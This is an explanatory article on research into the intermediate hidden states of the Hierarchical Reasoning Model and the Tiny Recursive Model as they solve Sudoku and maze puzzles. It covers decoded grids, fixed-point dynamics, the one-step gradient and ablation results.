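# What the intermediate states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model reveal about how they solve Sudoku and mazes

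## How the two models work and what their intermediate states are

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are small neural networks that solve grid puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes. Both repeatedly apply the same few layers to two hidden states, which are arrays of numbers that hold the work so far, and read the answer from one of them. An ordinary network passes its input through its layers only once. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced HRM, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) simplified it into TRM.

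Neither model writes any text while working toward its answer, so the sequence of hidden states is the only record of how it got there. These states are unusually easy to inspect because the layer that produces the final answer also works on earlier states, which lets researchers print a provisional Sudoku grid after every step. Researchers can also overwrite a state halfway through a run, or train a classifier to find out what the state contains. Those who have done so disagree about what the states show. Some think the models plan, others that they gradually improve a draft, and others that they do something close to guessing.

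### The two benchmarks

Nearly all of this work uses two sets of puzzles that Wang and colleagues released with HRM. One of them, Sudoku-Extreme, consists of 9×9 Sudokus with one solution each. The model receives the 81 cells row by row, with a special symbol for a blank, and returns a digit for every cell. The puzzles come from a pool of about 1.15 million easy Sudokus and 3.1 million hard ones, including some that enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult. Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a fast conventional solver, has to guess and backtrack. It does so 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade Sudokus. The developers train on only 1,000 of these puzzles, plus variants made by shuffles that respect the rules, such as swapping two digits throughout the grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau tests on about 423,000 others.

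Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each on a 30×30 grid. Every input cell is blocked, free, the start or the goal, and the model has to return the same grid with a shortest path marked. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest path has a length above 110.

Both benchmarks count whole puzzles, so a Sudoku with 80 of its 81 cells correct is a failure. Cell accuracy, the share of individual cells that are right, is a much more lenient measure, especially on mazes. The path takes up roughly an eighth of a 900-cell grid, so a model that copied its input could get close to 88% of the cells right and solve nothing. Counting whole puzzles, HRM solves 55.0% of the test Sudokus and 74.5% of the test mazes, and TRM solves 87.4% and 85.3%. In mid-2025 Wang and colleagues compared HRM with three language models, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high, which all scored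 0% on both sets. Those scores don't show how later language models would do.

### One outer step of HRM

Both of HRM's states hold a vector of 512 numbers for each position in the grid. The high-level state, z_H, is the one from which the output layer takes the answer. The low-level state, z_L, changes more often, and no layer turns it into an answer directly. Each state has its own network, f_H and f_L. The two are four-layer Transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which every position can draw on every other. Wang and colleagues define the updates as follows, where x is the puzzle after an input layer has turned its symbols into vectors:

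```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)     at every low-level update
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)        once after every T low-level updates
```

In the formula printed in "Hierarchical Reasoning Model", f_H receives the second-to-last z_L of the cycle, but in the paper's text and in Jolicoeur-Martineau's rendering of the code, it receives the last one. The networks add their inputs together. Only the low-level update takes the puzzle x as input, so any information z_H holds about the clues came through z_L.

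With the released settings the model makes two low-level updates and one high-level update, and then does the same again:

```
1.  z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
2.  z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
3.  z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)
4.  z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
5.  z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)     training follows gradients
6.  z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)         through these two updates only
```

Both states start each run with values that Wang and colleagues drew at random once and reused for every puzzle. Update 1 combines these values with the clues, which makes z_L depend on the puzzle. Update 2 changes z_L again and leaves z_H unchanged. Update 3 uses z_L to update z_H, which then depends on the puzzle for the first time. Updates 4 to 6 repeat the pattern, with the low-level network using the new z_H. The output layer then scores every possible symbol for each cell and picks the most likely one. This step, called decoding,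 turns a state into a grid, and researchers can apply it at any point in the run.

These six inner updates make up one outer step. The Sudoku version has 27.3 million parameters and takes at most 16 outer steps, or 96 inner updates, according to zbloss's *HRM Sudoku Extreme*, a conversion of the released model. Each update passes through four layers, so a full run is as deep as a 384-layer network, although the model stores weights for only eight layers.

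Both states, z_H and z_L, carry over from one outer step to the next, which matters for any experiment that alters them. The literature is not quite consistent on this. Ren and Liu (2026), in an appendix to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write that HRM resets z_L at the start of every outer step and carries over only z_H. Wang and colleagues define the carried state as the pair of z_H and z_L, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's pseudocode also carries both. The version that carries both is safer to rely on. When Wang and colleagues write of a "reset" of the low-level module, they mean that a new z_H changes what the low-level updates work from.

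Nothing in a run is random. The same puzzle with the same weights gives the same sequence of states every time.

### What TRM changes

TRM keeps the two states and drops the second network. A single network of two layers makes both kinds of update, and Jolicoeur-Martineau renames the states: z_H becomes y, the current answer, and z_L becomes z, the latent reasoning state. One outer step runs as follows:

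```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 6 times:   z ← net(x + y + z)
    once:             y ← net(y + z)
```

The network's two jobs differ only in whether the input includes the puzzle, x. The network updates z when x is included and y when it isn't. TRM makes 21 inner updates per outer step, compared with HRM's 6, for a total of 336 in a run of 16 outer steps.

TRM's network has two versions. One uses self-attention, the Transformer's mechanism for passing information between positions. It has 7 million parameters and solves 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. The other replaces attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of weighted sums that mixes the positions in a fixed pattern. The MLP version has 5 million parameters for Sudoku and solves 87.4% of the puzzles, but it solves none of the mazes. A result about TRM's states on Sudoku may therefore concern a different network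 from a result about its states on mazes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets z_H, which she renames y, as the proposed solution in embedded form rather than as a higher-level state. On her account, z_L, renamed z, acts like a written chain of thought, preserving how the model arrived at that solution. The model needs both because, without y, it would have to store the proposed solution in z.

The two papers and their successors use different words for the same parts.

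| Term | In HRM | In TRM |
|---|---|---|
| High-level state, z_H | state of the H-module | y, current answer |
| Low-level state, z_L | state of the L-module | z, latent reasoning |
| Inner update | one update of the L- or H-module | one application of the network |
| Several low-level updates and then one high-level update | cycle; 2 per outer step | recursion process; 3 per outer step |
| Outer step | forward pass, segment | supervision step |

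The letter T has a different meaning in each model. In HRM it is the number of low-level updates in a cycle, and in TRM it is the number of recursion processes in an outer step. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, calls the repetition of outer steps the "outer refinement loop" in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

### Deep supervision and halting

Both models use deep supervision during training. After each outer step, the model decodes z_H into an answer, and the training program compares every cell with the solution and updates the weights. The next outer step starts from the current values of both states, but these are detached from the computation that produced them, so gradients don't flow from a later outer step back into an earlier one.

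Training scores each outer step only on the answer that step produces, so it does not reward a z_H that decodes badly now but would help the model three steps later. Ren and Liu describe all the outer steps as sharing the goal of solving the hard puzzle in a single step. Training could still produce a plan that spans several outer steps, but only as a by-product.

A small additional output, the halting head, determines when the model stops working on a puzzle. In HRM, it takes z_H and produces two values between 0 and 1, one for stopping and one for continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values that the head produces after the next outer step. The model stops when the first value exceeds the second, or after 16 steps. Wang and colleagues impose a minimum number of steps on a random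 fraction of puzzles so that training includes some longer runs. Computing the second target requires an extra pass through the model. TRM avoids this pass by training the head only to predict whether the answer is correct.

According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, this halting happens only during training, and test runs go through all 16 steps. She also notes that the average Sudoku in HRM's training gets fewer than two outer steps before the program moves on. Late outer steps are therefore rare in training, so the states' behavior at step 12 depends more on how the trained update behaves when repeated than on training at that step.

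### Fixed points, basins and gain

Once training is over, an outer step is a fixed rule that turns one pair of states into the next. The useful vocabulary for such rules comes from the study of dynamical systems, and a rule for a single number is enough to explain it:

```
z → z − 0.25(z³ − z)
```

A fixed point is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Here the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1, where z³ − z is zero. The derivative of the rule is 1.25 − 0.75z², and its size is the local gain, the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point. At −1 and +1 the gain is 0.5, so each step halves a small displacement, which makes these points attractors. At 0 the gain is 1.25, so each step increases a small displacement by a quarter and z moves away from 0.

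Two runs that start close together, on either side of 0, show what follows from this.

| Step | From 0.1 | From −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.155 | −0.155 |
| 3 | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| 4 | 0.240 | −0.240 |
| 8 | 0.532 | −0.532 |
| 12 | 0.879 | −0.879 |
| 16 | 0.989 | −0.989 |

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting values that end at it. Every start between 0 and about 2.2 ends at +1, and every start between about −2.2 and 0 ends at −1. If +1 represents the correct solution of a puzzle, then −1 is a spurious fixed point, a wrong answer where the run settles as firmly as it would at the solution.

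The toy rule also shows two ways to misread a run. First, the decoded answer can jump even though the state moves smoothly. If we decode z by rounding it to the nearest whole number, the run from 0.1 decodes to 0 up to step 7 and to 1 from step 8 onwards. Second, a run can look stuck when it is still moving towards +1. A run from 0.001 has only reached 0.036 after 16 steps, but it rounds to 1 at step 29. A long plateau can therefore mean that the state has fallen into a trap, or that it started close to a border and has not yet moved far from it.

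A run may never settle. Starting from 3, the toy rule goes to −3, then back to 3, and so on. Trained models can also settle or cycle. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) includes a Sudoku run whose state had almost stopped changing within 512 updates, on a wrong grid. The grid obeyed the row, column and box rules but had overwritten one of the given clues. In a run on Tapa, another type of logic puzzle, the state returned to the same place every seven updates, also with a wrong answer.

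The states of HRM and TRM contain tens of thousands of numbers, so a displacement can shrink in one direction while it grows in another. The derivative becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J, which gives the effect of a small change in any part of the state on every part of the next state. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) measure the gain along the direction in which the state is about to move. They take the step from one state to the next, scale it to length 1 and multiply it by J. The length of the result is the gain. A gain below 1 means that a small displacement in that direction shrinks at the next step. Displacements in other directions may still grow, so they also compute the largest gain over all directions.

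### The one-step gradient

Wang and colleagues introduced fixed points into the theory of HRM as part of its training method, before anyone had looked for them in trained models. Adjusting the weights θ requires computing how the final state depends on them. The standard method, backpropagation through time, stores every intermediate state and traces the influence of the weights back through all the updates, so its memory use grows with the number of updates. Wang and colleagues avoid this growth with an argument from deep equilibrium models, an earlier family of networks that compute their output as a fixed point.

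Suppose that the high-level state has reached a fixed point z* of the combined update F. A change in the weights then affects z* in two ways, directly through F and indirectly because z* is also the input of F:

```
z* = F(z*, θ)
dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ
dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ
```

Here I is the identity matrix, and J is evaluated at z*. Inverting I − J is expensive, but the inverse equals a series:

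```
(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …
```

The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I, which gives dz*/dθ ≈ ∂F/∂θ, the effect of the weights on the last update alone. Wang and colleagues also apply this shortcut to the low-level state. The training signal therefore runs from the answer through only the last high-level update and the last low-level update to the puzzle. Memory use stays the same however long the run is.

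The derivation requires F to be smooth and I − J to have an inverse, which are mild conditions. It also requires the state to be at a fixed point when the gradient is taken, and J to be small there. The toy rule illustrates the last condition. At +1, where the gain is 0.5, the exact factor is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the one-step version uses 1, so the adjustment has the right sign but half the right size. At 0, where the gain is 1.25, the series 1 + 1.25 + 1.56 + … grows without limit, so it no longer equals the inverse.

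Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM gives little reason to assume its state reaches a fixed point. Its code never iterates until the state stops changing. It makes four updates and then treats the next two as if the state had reached a fixed point. Wang and colleagues show a plot in which the changes shrink over time, but she points out that it comes from a version with seven cycles of seven updates, while the experiments use two cycles of two. TRM's procedure doesn't depend on a fixed point. It runs two recursion processes without gradients and then backpropagates through all seven updates of the third. Near a fixed point, this would amount to keeping more terms of the series. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) makes that connection for a related model that differentiates its last few steps. In the toy example, three steps would give 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 of the exact 2.

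HRM's training can work even when its state has not settled and the theory behind the one-step gradient fails. The gradient is still the correct gradient of the current answer with respect to the last two updates, with everything before them held constant. HRM's success is therefore not evidence that its states settle, and only measuring the trained models can show whether they do.

### Four descriptions of what the states are doing

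Wang and colleagues say that HRM's high-level module does "slow, abstract planning" and directs the strategy, while the low-level module carries out the search or refinement that each stage requires. If this is right, z_H should hold both a draft of the answer and something like a subgoal, such as which part of the grid to work on next, and changing the subgoal should redirect the low-level updates that follow. A model without a separate slow state should also do worse. Decoded grids cannot test the idea by themselves, because decoding extracts only the draft, and a vector of 512 numbers per cell can hold far more than a digit. Testing it requires patching, which copies a state from another run or step into the current one, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of the puzzle from the state.

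Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of TRM implies gradual refinement, in which each outer step improves the current answer. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) reach a similar view of HRM in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describing it as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". If the models work this way, the number of wrong cells should fall gradually within a single run. Freezing z_H early should reduce accuracy more than freezing it late, and moving a late z_H into an early step should help the run reach its answer sooner.

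If a model settles at a fixed point, its updates should shrink towards zero, small disturbances to its state should die out, and extra steps should not change its answer. These conditions concern only how the state moves, so a model can meet them all and still give a wrong answer. Krishna and colleagues therefore measure separately whether the decoded grid is correct, how far the state still moves at each step, and whether a small disturbance grows or fades. A grid can be correct while the state is still moving, because decoding depends only on which symbol is most likely in each cell.

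Ren and Liu describe HRM as "guessing", meaning that a run heads for the first fixed point it comes across, correct or spurious, without any strategy for searching among them. The model is deterministic, so this guessing is not random. If HRM guesses in this sense, the error should stay high and flat for many steps and then vanish in one, with most of the steps before the drop contributing little. The starting point should largely decide the outcome. Fresh attempts at the same puzzle with its digits renamed should succeed on many puzzles where the original attempt failed.

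The four accounts overlap. A model that refines its draft may also settle at a fixed point, and guessing, as Ren and Liu use the term, requires fixed points for the model to fall into. But refinement and guessing are conflicting accounts of what happens within a single run, and an average over many puzzles can be misleading about this. Suppose sixteen Sudokus each go from thirty wrong cells to none in a single jump, the first at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on up to step 16. Their average error falls in a straight line, even though none of the runs improved gradually.

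## How HRM's authors decoded its steps, and the search they saw

Wang and colleagues published the first pictures of single HRM runs in the paper that introduced the model. They printed its provisional answers for one maze, one Sudoku and two ARC-AGI tasks, which are grid puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. The Sudoku run looked to them like a search with backtracking. They also measured how far each of the model's two states moves at each update and how many dimensions it uses, and they interpreted both results as signs that a slow module and a fast one divide the work.

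### Printing a grid in the middle of a run

During a cycle only z_L changes, so decoding z_H directly would print the same grid until the high-level network next ran. Wang and colleagues get around this by running the high-level network early and decoding the result:

```
z̄ = f_H(z_H, z_L)     an extra high-level update
ȳ = f_O(z̄)            the output layer, which gives the printed grid
```

The extra update only produces the grid, and the run continues from the original z_H and z_L. Each grid is the answer HRM would give if it updated z_H and stopped at that moment. Because z̄ combines both states, the grids can't show which one holds the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau later examined this question by decoding TRM's states separately. The extra update may also fall in the middle of a cycle, where f_H never runs during training, so a poor grid there could be partly due to the decoding method.

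It isn't clear how much computation separates one grid from the next. The paper numbers the grids with the letter i, which elsewhere counts low-level updates within one outer step. The released settings have only four such updates per outer step, but the Sudoku sequence has eight grids, numbered 0 to 7. Either the sequence runs across several outer steps, or it comes from a model with longer cycles, or i counts outer steps here. In each case, at least one low-level update must have come before grid 0, because that grid already contains every clue and f_H doesn't receive the clues.

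### What the authors saw

Wang and colleagues write that on the maze, HRM "appears to initially explore several potential paths simultaneously". It then drops blocked or inefficient routes, draws a rough outline of the solution and refines it several times. On the Sudoku, they write, its strategy "resembles a depth-first search approach", because it tries possible solutions and backtracks from dead ends. On ARC, the model instead made small adjustments that steadily improved the grid, which Wang and colleagues compare to hill climbing.

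Wang and colleagues say that a definitive account of the algorithm is beyond the paper's scope and needs further research. But in the same passage they state without qualification that Sudoku "involves frequent backtracking". They also suggest that the model is likely choosing an effective strategy for each task. However, they trained a separate HRM for each benchmark, so no single model had these strategies to choose between. The differences in strategy could come from the training data alone.

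### One Sudoku, cell by cell

The Sudoku in the figure has 27 clues and 54 blanks, and the last of the eight grids is the correct solution. The puzzle's third row, where the only clue is the 2, develops as follows.

```
grid 0    6 5 1 2 7 9 7 3 4
grid 1    6 5 1 2 8 9 7 3 4
grid 2    6 5 1 2 8 8 7 3 4
grid 3    6 5 1 2 8 9 7 3 4
grid 4    6 5 3 2 1 8 7 6 4
grid 5    9 5 1 2 8 8 7 3 4
grid 6    8 5 3 2 1 9 7 6 4
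grid 7    8 5 3 2 1 9 7 6 4
```

In grid 4 the third, fifth and eighth cells switch to 3, 1 and 6, which are all correct. In grid 5 they go back to 1, 8 and 3, and in grid 6 they return to the correct digits and stay there.

The counts below come from comparing every grid with the solution. "Repeats" measures how badly a grid breaks the rules by adding up the number of digits missing from each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, so a solved Sudoku scores zero.

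| Grid | Wrong cells | Cells changed since the last grid | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | – | 39 |
| 1 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 23 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Six cells take a new digit in grid 4 and go back to their old one in grid 5. This looks like backtracking, and is presumably the kind of change Wang and colleagues had in mind. But going back made four of the six cells wrong and only one correct, so if the model was retreating from a dead end, it mostly gave up correct digits. Five of the six then returned to their grid 4 digits in grid 6.

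The third row suggests another explanation. In grid 4 it has two 6s, a wrong one in the first cell and a correct one in the eighth. Replacing either would have resolved the conflict, but both cells changed, and grid 5 has no 6 in that row. We'd expect this if HRM updates all the conflicting cells at once, before a change in one can affect the others. HRM's networks do recompute every position at each update, so the explanation fits the architecture, but the evidence here is one incident in one puzzle.

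### What would count as backtracking

The term has a precise meaning for conventional solvers. *G-RRM* (2026), a paper on combining such solvers with recurrent networks, describes the procedure for Sudoku. The solver picks an empty cell, enters a digit that the rules allow and moves on to another. When some empty cell has no allowed digit left, the solver undoes its most recent entry and tries an alternative. Because the search is systematic, it always finds a solution if there is one.

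*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) prints the log of a search like this. At one point the solver guesses 6 for a cell that could be 6 or 8. It fills in 34 more cells before it finds one with no candidates. It then replaces the 6 with an 8 and starts filling in cells again.

Some of the obvious differences between HRM's grids and this solver's are weak evidence that the two work differently. HRM changes up to 20 cells between grids, but snapshots of this solver would also differ in many cells, because withdrawing one guess also removes the 34 entries that followed from it. HRM's grids are always full and break the rules until the very end, while a backtracking solver works with partly empty grids that obey them. But HRM's output layer gives the most likely symbol for every cell, and training rewards only digits, so the decoded grid couldn't show a cell as undecided even if HRM's hidden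 state represented it that way.

A more telling difference is that a backtracking solver must remember which choice it made last and which digits it has already ruled out. The eight decoded grids don't show whether HRM keeps such a record. Researchers could use a probe to look for one in the states. They could also count reversals over thousands of puzzles and check whether they are more frequent on puzzles where tdoku, the conventional solver used to grade Sudoku-Extreme, has to guess more often. Wang and colleagues report neither test. They also don't compare the sequence with one from another network, or show any Sudoku that HRM failed to solve, although it fails on 45% of the test puzzles.

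They do report that extra outer steps help a lot on Sudoku and hardly at all on ARC. A model trained with at most 8 outer steps became more accurate on Sudoku when it ran for 16. Both a search and gradual refinement would benefit from more steps, so this result doesn't show that the model searches.

Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, reproduce the same Sudoku sequence and draw the opposite conclusion. They write that violations of the rules gradually disappear and that the model "isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining." The counts don't fit this well either. Repeats fall to 15 by grid 2, then rise to 25 just before the solution appears. The number of wrong cells falls overall, but it barely changes from grid 1 to grid 3, and 12 of the last 14 errors disappear in a single step.

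*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) decodes a much cleaner example of steady refinement, a Sudoku run in which another recursive model goes from 31 correct cells to 53, 60 and 74 before solving the puzzle. The paper also shows a failed run, with only 43 of the 81 cells correct after 18 steps. A single run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, particularly if the model solved the puzzle.

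I'd expect the maze picture to be even harder to interpret.

Decoding chooses each cell's symbol separately and marks a cell as part of the path when "path" scores higher than "free". If only one of two separate routes can be right, a model with well-calibrated scores couldn't rate both as more likely than not. Several routes appearing at once may therefore mean only that the model marks too many cells as path early on, rather than that it compares whole routes.

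Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, decoded the released HRM and TRM models on mazes, Sudoku and ARC tasks. They found that much of the final structure was already present after the first step. They describe the decoded grids as observational, because the grids can't show which positions influence later updates.

### Hierarchical convergence

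The second piece of evidence is how the states move. Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle quickly, after which further updates do almost nothing. Wang and colleagues designed HRM to avoid this through what they call hierarchical convergence. While z_H stays fixed, z_L moves towards an equilibrium that depends on z_H. The high-level network then updates z_H, which moves the equilibrium, and z_L starts settling again.

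A rule for single numbers shows the pattern:

```
z_L ← (z_L + z_H) / 2
```

If z_H is 8 and z_L starts at 0, z_L goes to 4, 6 and 7, moving by 4, 2 and 1. If z_H then changes to 16, z_L goes to 11.5 and 13.75, moving by 4.5 and 2.25. The size of each move is called the residual. It shrinks within a cycle and jumps whenever z_H changes.

Wang and colleagues plot residuals for HRM, a standard recurrent network and a deep network without recurrence. HRM's low-level residual shrinks within each cycle and spikes after each high-level update, while its high-level residual declines steadily. The recurrent network's residual soon approaches zero. In the deep network, large residuals occur mainly in the first and last layers. The HRM in this plot was trained on the full set of 3.8 million Sudokus, whereas the HRM that solves 55% of the test set was trained on 1,000 puzzles.

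The spikes show that z_L responds to z_H. Wang and colleagues also say that the high-level module directs the overall strategy, but the plot can't establish that. The averaging rule above produces the same spikes without having a strategy. Changing an input disturbs any network that settles, whether the new input is a subgoal, a revised draft of the answer or noise.

Jolicoeur-Martineau questions whether the states settle at all. She points out that the plot comes from a version of HRM with longer cycles than the one in the experiments, which could matter a great deal. Under the averaging rule, the seven updates per cycle used for the plot leave less than 1% of the original distance to the equilibrium, while the two used in the experiments leave 25%. HRM may settle at a quite different rate, but two updates give it little time to do so.

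She also argues that the plot doesn't show a fixed point even with the longer cycles. The residual of z_H stays clearly above zero at every step, while the residual of z_L gets closer to zero only after many cycles and remains well above it. She judges the one-step gradient by z_L's state after the first low-level update of a cycle, when it is still very far from settled. She grants that residuals generally shrink over time, but disputes how far they shrink.

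Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that HRM's states keep changing, because later updates can then do useful work. This is in some tension with their derivation of the one-step gradient, which assumes that the states have reached a fixed point, where they stop changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried enforcing that assumption in TRM by replacing its recursion with a procedure that iterates towards a fixed point. Training became slower and the model generalized worse, so she concludes that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

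Her objections rest on her reading of a published plot. Miyanishi and Morimura measured how much the states change in the released models, which use the shorter cycles. On mazes, both states change sharply in the first step and much less afterward. On Sudoku, the changes shrink over several steps, and on ARC tasks they don't drop at any clear point. This supports gradual settling over a whole Sudoku run, but it doesn't show that z_L reaches an equilibrium within each cycle, which hierarchical convergence requires.

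### How many dimensions each state uses

Wang and colleagues also compare the two states using the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions a set of states varies in. They collect states from many runs, compute the variance λ along each principal direction and combine the variances:

```
PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)
```

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

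| | z_L | z_H |
|---|---|---|
| Trained HRM, 100 Sudokus | 30.22 | 89.95 |
| Untrained HRM, random weights | 42.09 | 40.75 |

Training roughly doubled the ratio for z_H and lowered it for z_L. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of Sudokus from 10 to 100, the ratio for z_H grew in the trained model, while the ratio for z_L stayed about the same. Neither grew in the untrained model. The trained model's ratio for z_H was about 3 times its ratio for z_L. Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse cortex, where the ratio in higher areas is about 2.25 times the ratio in lower ones, and suggest that HRM has learned a similar organization.

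The untrained control rules out the architecture alone as the cause of the extra dimensions, but it can't show what those dimensions contain. The output layer has to read 81 digits from z_H, and the digits differ from puzzle to puzzle. A z_H that held only a draft answer could therefore also vary in many directions, and in more of them as the number of puzzles grew. An untrained model has no draft answer, so the control can't separate this explanation from abstract planning. Miyanishi and Morimura's results give a further reason to doubt the planning explanation. When they disturbed single cells, the effects within the high-level state stayed at least as local as those within the low-level state, although they could spread further over later cycles.

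Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They consider restricting the dimensions of z_H to see whether performance suffers, but note that this could also disrupt training, making the result hard to interpret. Altering the states of a trained model avoids that problem.

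## The Tiny Recursive Model: one state holds the answer, the other does not

The grids that Wang and colleagues printed mix HRM's two states. Jolicoeur-Martineau instead applied a trained TRM's output layer directly to z_H and z_L separately, and printed both results for one Sudoku.

She uses the example to support her view that z_H is the current answer, not a higher level of reasoning. She writes that z_L doesn't correspond to a solution, but that the network can turn it into one when it next updates z_H. On this view, z_L holds the working that the network will use to improve the draft in z_H.

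### The decoded Sudoku

The puzzle has 25 clues. Dots mark blank cells.

```
puzzle               decoded z_H          decoded z_L
. . . . . . 8 3 1    5 2 6 7 9 4 8 3 1    5 . 5 4 9 4 . 6 3
. 9 . . 6 8 . 7 .    3 9 1 2 6 8 4 7 5    4 . 3 1 . . 4 6 5
. . . 3 . 5 . . .    4 8 7 3 1 5 2 9 6    4 8 4 . 3 . 6 6 4
. 6 8 . . . . . .    1 6 8 5 3 2 7 4 9    9 . 6 5 3 . 5 4 .
. . . . . 6 . . 2    9 3 5 4 7 6 1 8 2    . 3 5 4 3 . 5 4 4
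7 4 . . . . . . 3    7 4 2 9 8 1 5 6 3    6 . 3 . 3 3 5 8 8
. . . . . 9 . . 4    8 7 3 1 5 9 6 2 4    3 3 3 6 5 . 6 6 4
2 . . . 4 . . 1 .    2 5 9 6 4 7 3 1 8    7 5 . 6 . 3 3 6 6
6 . . . 2 . . 5 7    6 1 4 8 5 3 9 5 7    4 3 4 8 . 3 6 6 4
```

The figure also includes the target, which matches the decoded z_H in all 81 cells. Both grids have a 5 in the fifth cell of the bottom row, which is a mistake because the puzzle gives a 2 there and the row has another 5. A solution from the dataset can't contradict the puzzle's clues, so presumably the mistake was made in preparing the figure and z_H decodes to the correct solution. But the shared mistake suggests that someone copied one grid from the other, so the figure may not show the model's raw output.

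The decoded z_L is useless as an answer. It leaves 18 cells blank and contains no 2s, and 55 of its 63 digits are 3, 4, 5 or 6. But it is related to the solution, since 24 of its digits are correct, whereas scattering the same 63 digits at random would give about 7. All but one of the 24 are in cells that the puzzle left empty.

A likely reason is that some of z_H carries over into z_L. Every low-level update starts from the sum of the puzzle, z_H and z_L, and TRM's layers add their output to their input, so part of z_H can pass through unchanged. The correct digits in z_L may therefore come from z_H rather than from any computation done in z_L.

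z_L also seems to carry information that the output layer can't decode. Clues can reach z_H only through z_L, yet the output layer recovers only one of the 25 clues from z_L and leaves 12 of the clue cells blank.

Training never applies the output layer to z_L, so nothing makes z_L readable through that layer. The example confirms that the two states differ in format, but it can't show that z_L lacks the answer. Researchers would have to train a separate probe on z_L to test that.

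The example also doesn't test whether the network can turn z_L into a solution. z_H is already correct, so the next update could give the right grid just by preserving z_H. Setting z_H to zero before that update would be a better test. Researchers have altered and probed both states in HRM, but HRM is a different network. And one solved puzzle doesn't show what z_H contains when TRM fails.

### One, two or seven states

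Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the model needs two states because it has to remember both its current answer and how it reached it. If so, one state should do worse than two. She sees no reason to split z_L further, so more than two shouldn't help.

She tested both predictions on Sudoku. The version with one state makes the same number of updates as TRM, and the output layer reads the only state there is:

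```
repeat 3 times:
    repeat 7 times:   z ← net(x, z)
```

The version with seven states keeps z_H and gives each of the six low-level updates a state of its own:

```
repeat 3 times:
    for i = 1 to 6:   z_i ← net(x, z_H, z_1, …, z_6)
    once:             z_H ← net(z_H, z_1, …, z_6)
```

TRM solves 87.4% of the test Sudokus with two states, 77.6% with seven and 71.9% with one. These results fit the predictions, but they don't isolate memory as the cause, because each variant also makes another change that could lower its score by itself. With one state, the output layer reads a state that changes at every update, whereas TRM's z_H changes only at every seventh. With seven, the model rewrites each low-level state once per recursion process instead of refining the same state six times.

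Her other tests on Sudoku help put these drops in perspective.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| HRM's halting method, with its extra pass | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for z_H and z_L | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with three low-level updates per recursion process | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Self-attention instead of the MLP | 74.7% |
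| Two recursion processes of two low-level updates | 73.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

The table gives a single score per version, but TRM's score varies between training runs. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of 83.6% over three runs. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026) trained TRM twice with a slightly different recipe. The runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% but ended training at 70.0% and 84.6%. A gap of five points is therefore weak evidence of a difference between versions, and even the 71.9% for one state falls between the final scores of those two runs.

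### Separate networks and longer gradients

The version with separate networks keeps both states but, like HRM, updates each with its own network. The score fell from 87.4% to 82.4%, even though the model had twice as many parameters. Separate networks should have helped if high-level planning and low-level work were different skills. However, the extra parameters could have caused the drop, since a larger network can more easily memorize 1,000 training puzzles.

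Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, removed that difference by comparing shared and separate networks with the same total number of parameters. Sharing worked better on mazes and on ARC-AGI-1, but separate networks were slightly better on Sudoku. So Jolicoeur-Martineau's result shows that TRM can do well on Sudoku without separate networks, but not that separate networks are harmful there. It also doesn't show what the states contain, because one network can process them differently depending on whether its input includes the puzzle.

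The one-step gradient has a much larger effect. With it, TRM solves 56.5% of the Sudokus, almost the same as HRM's 55.0%. More recursion doesn't make up for the difference. HRM, which uses this gradient, never got above 62.3% in the seven settings Jolicoeur-Martineau tried, which ranged from 9 to 168 layers per outer step.

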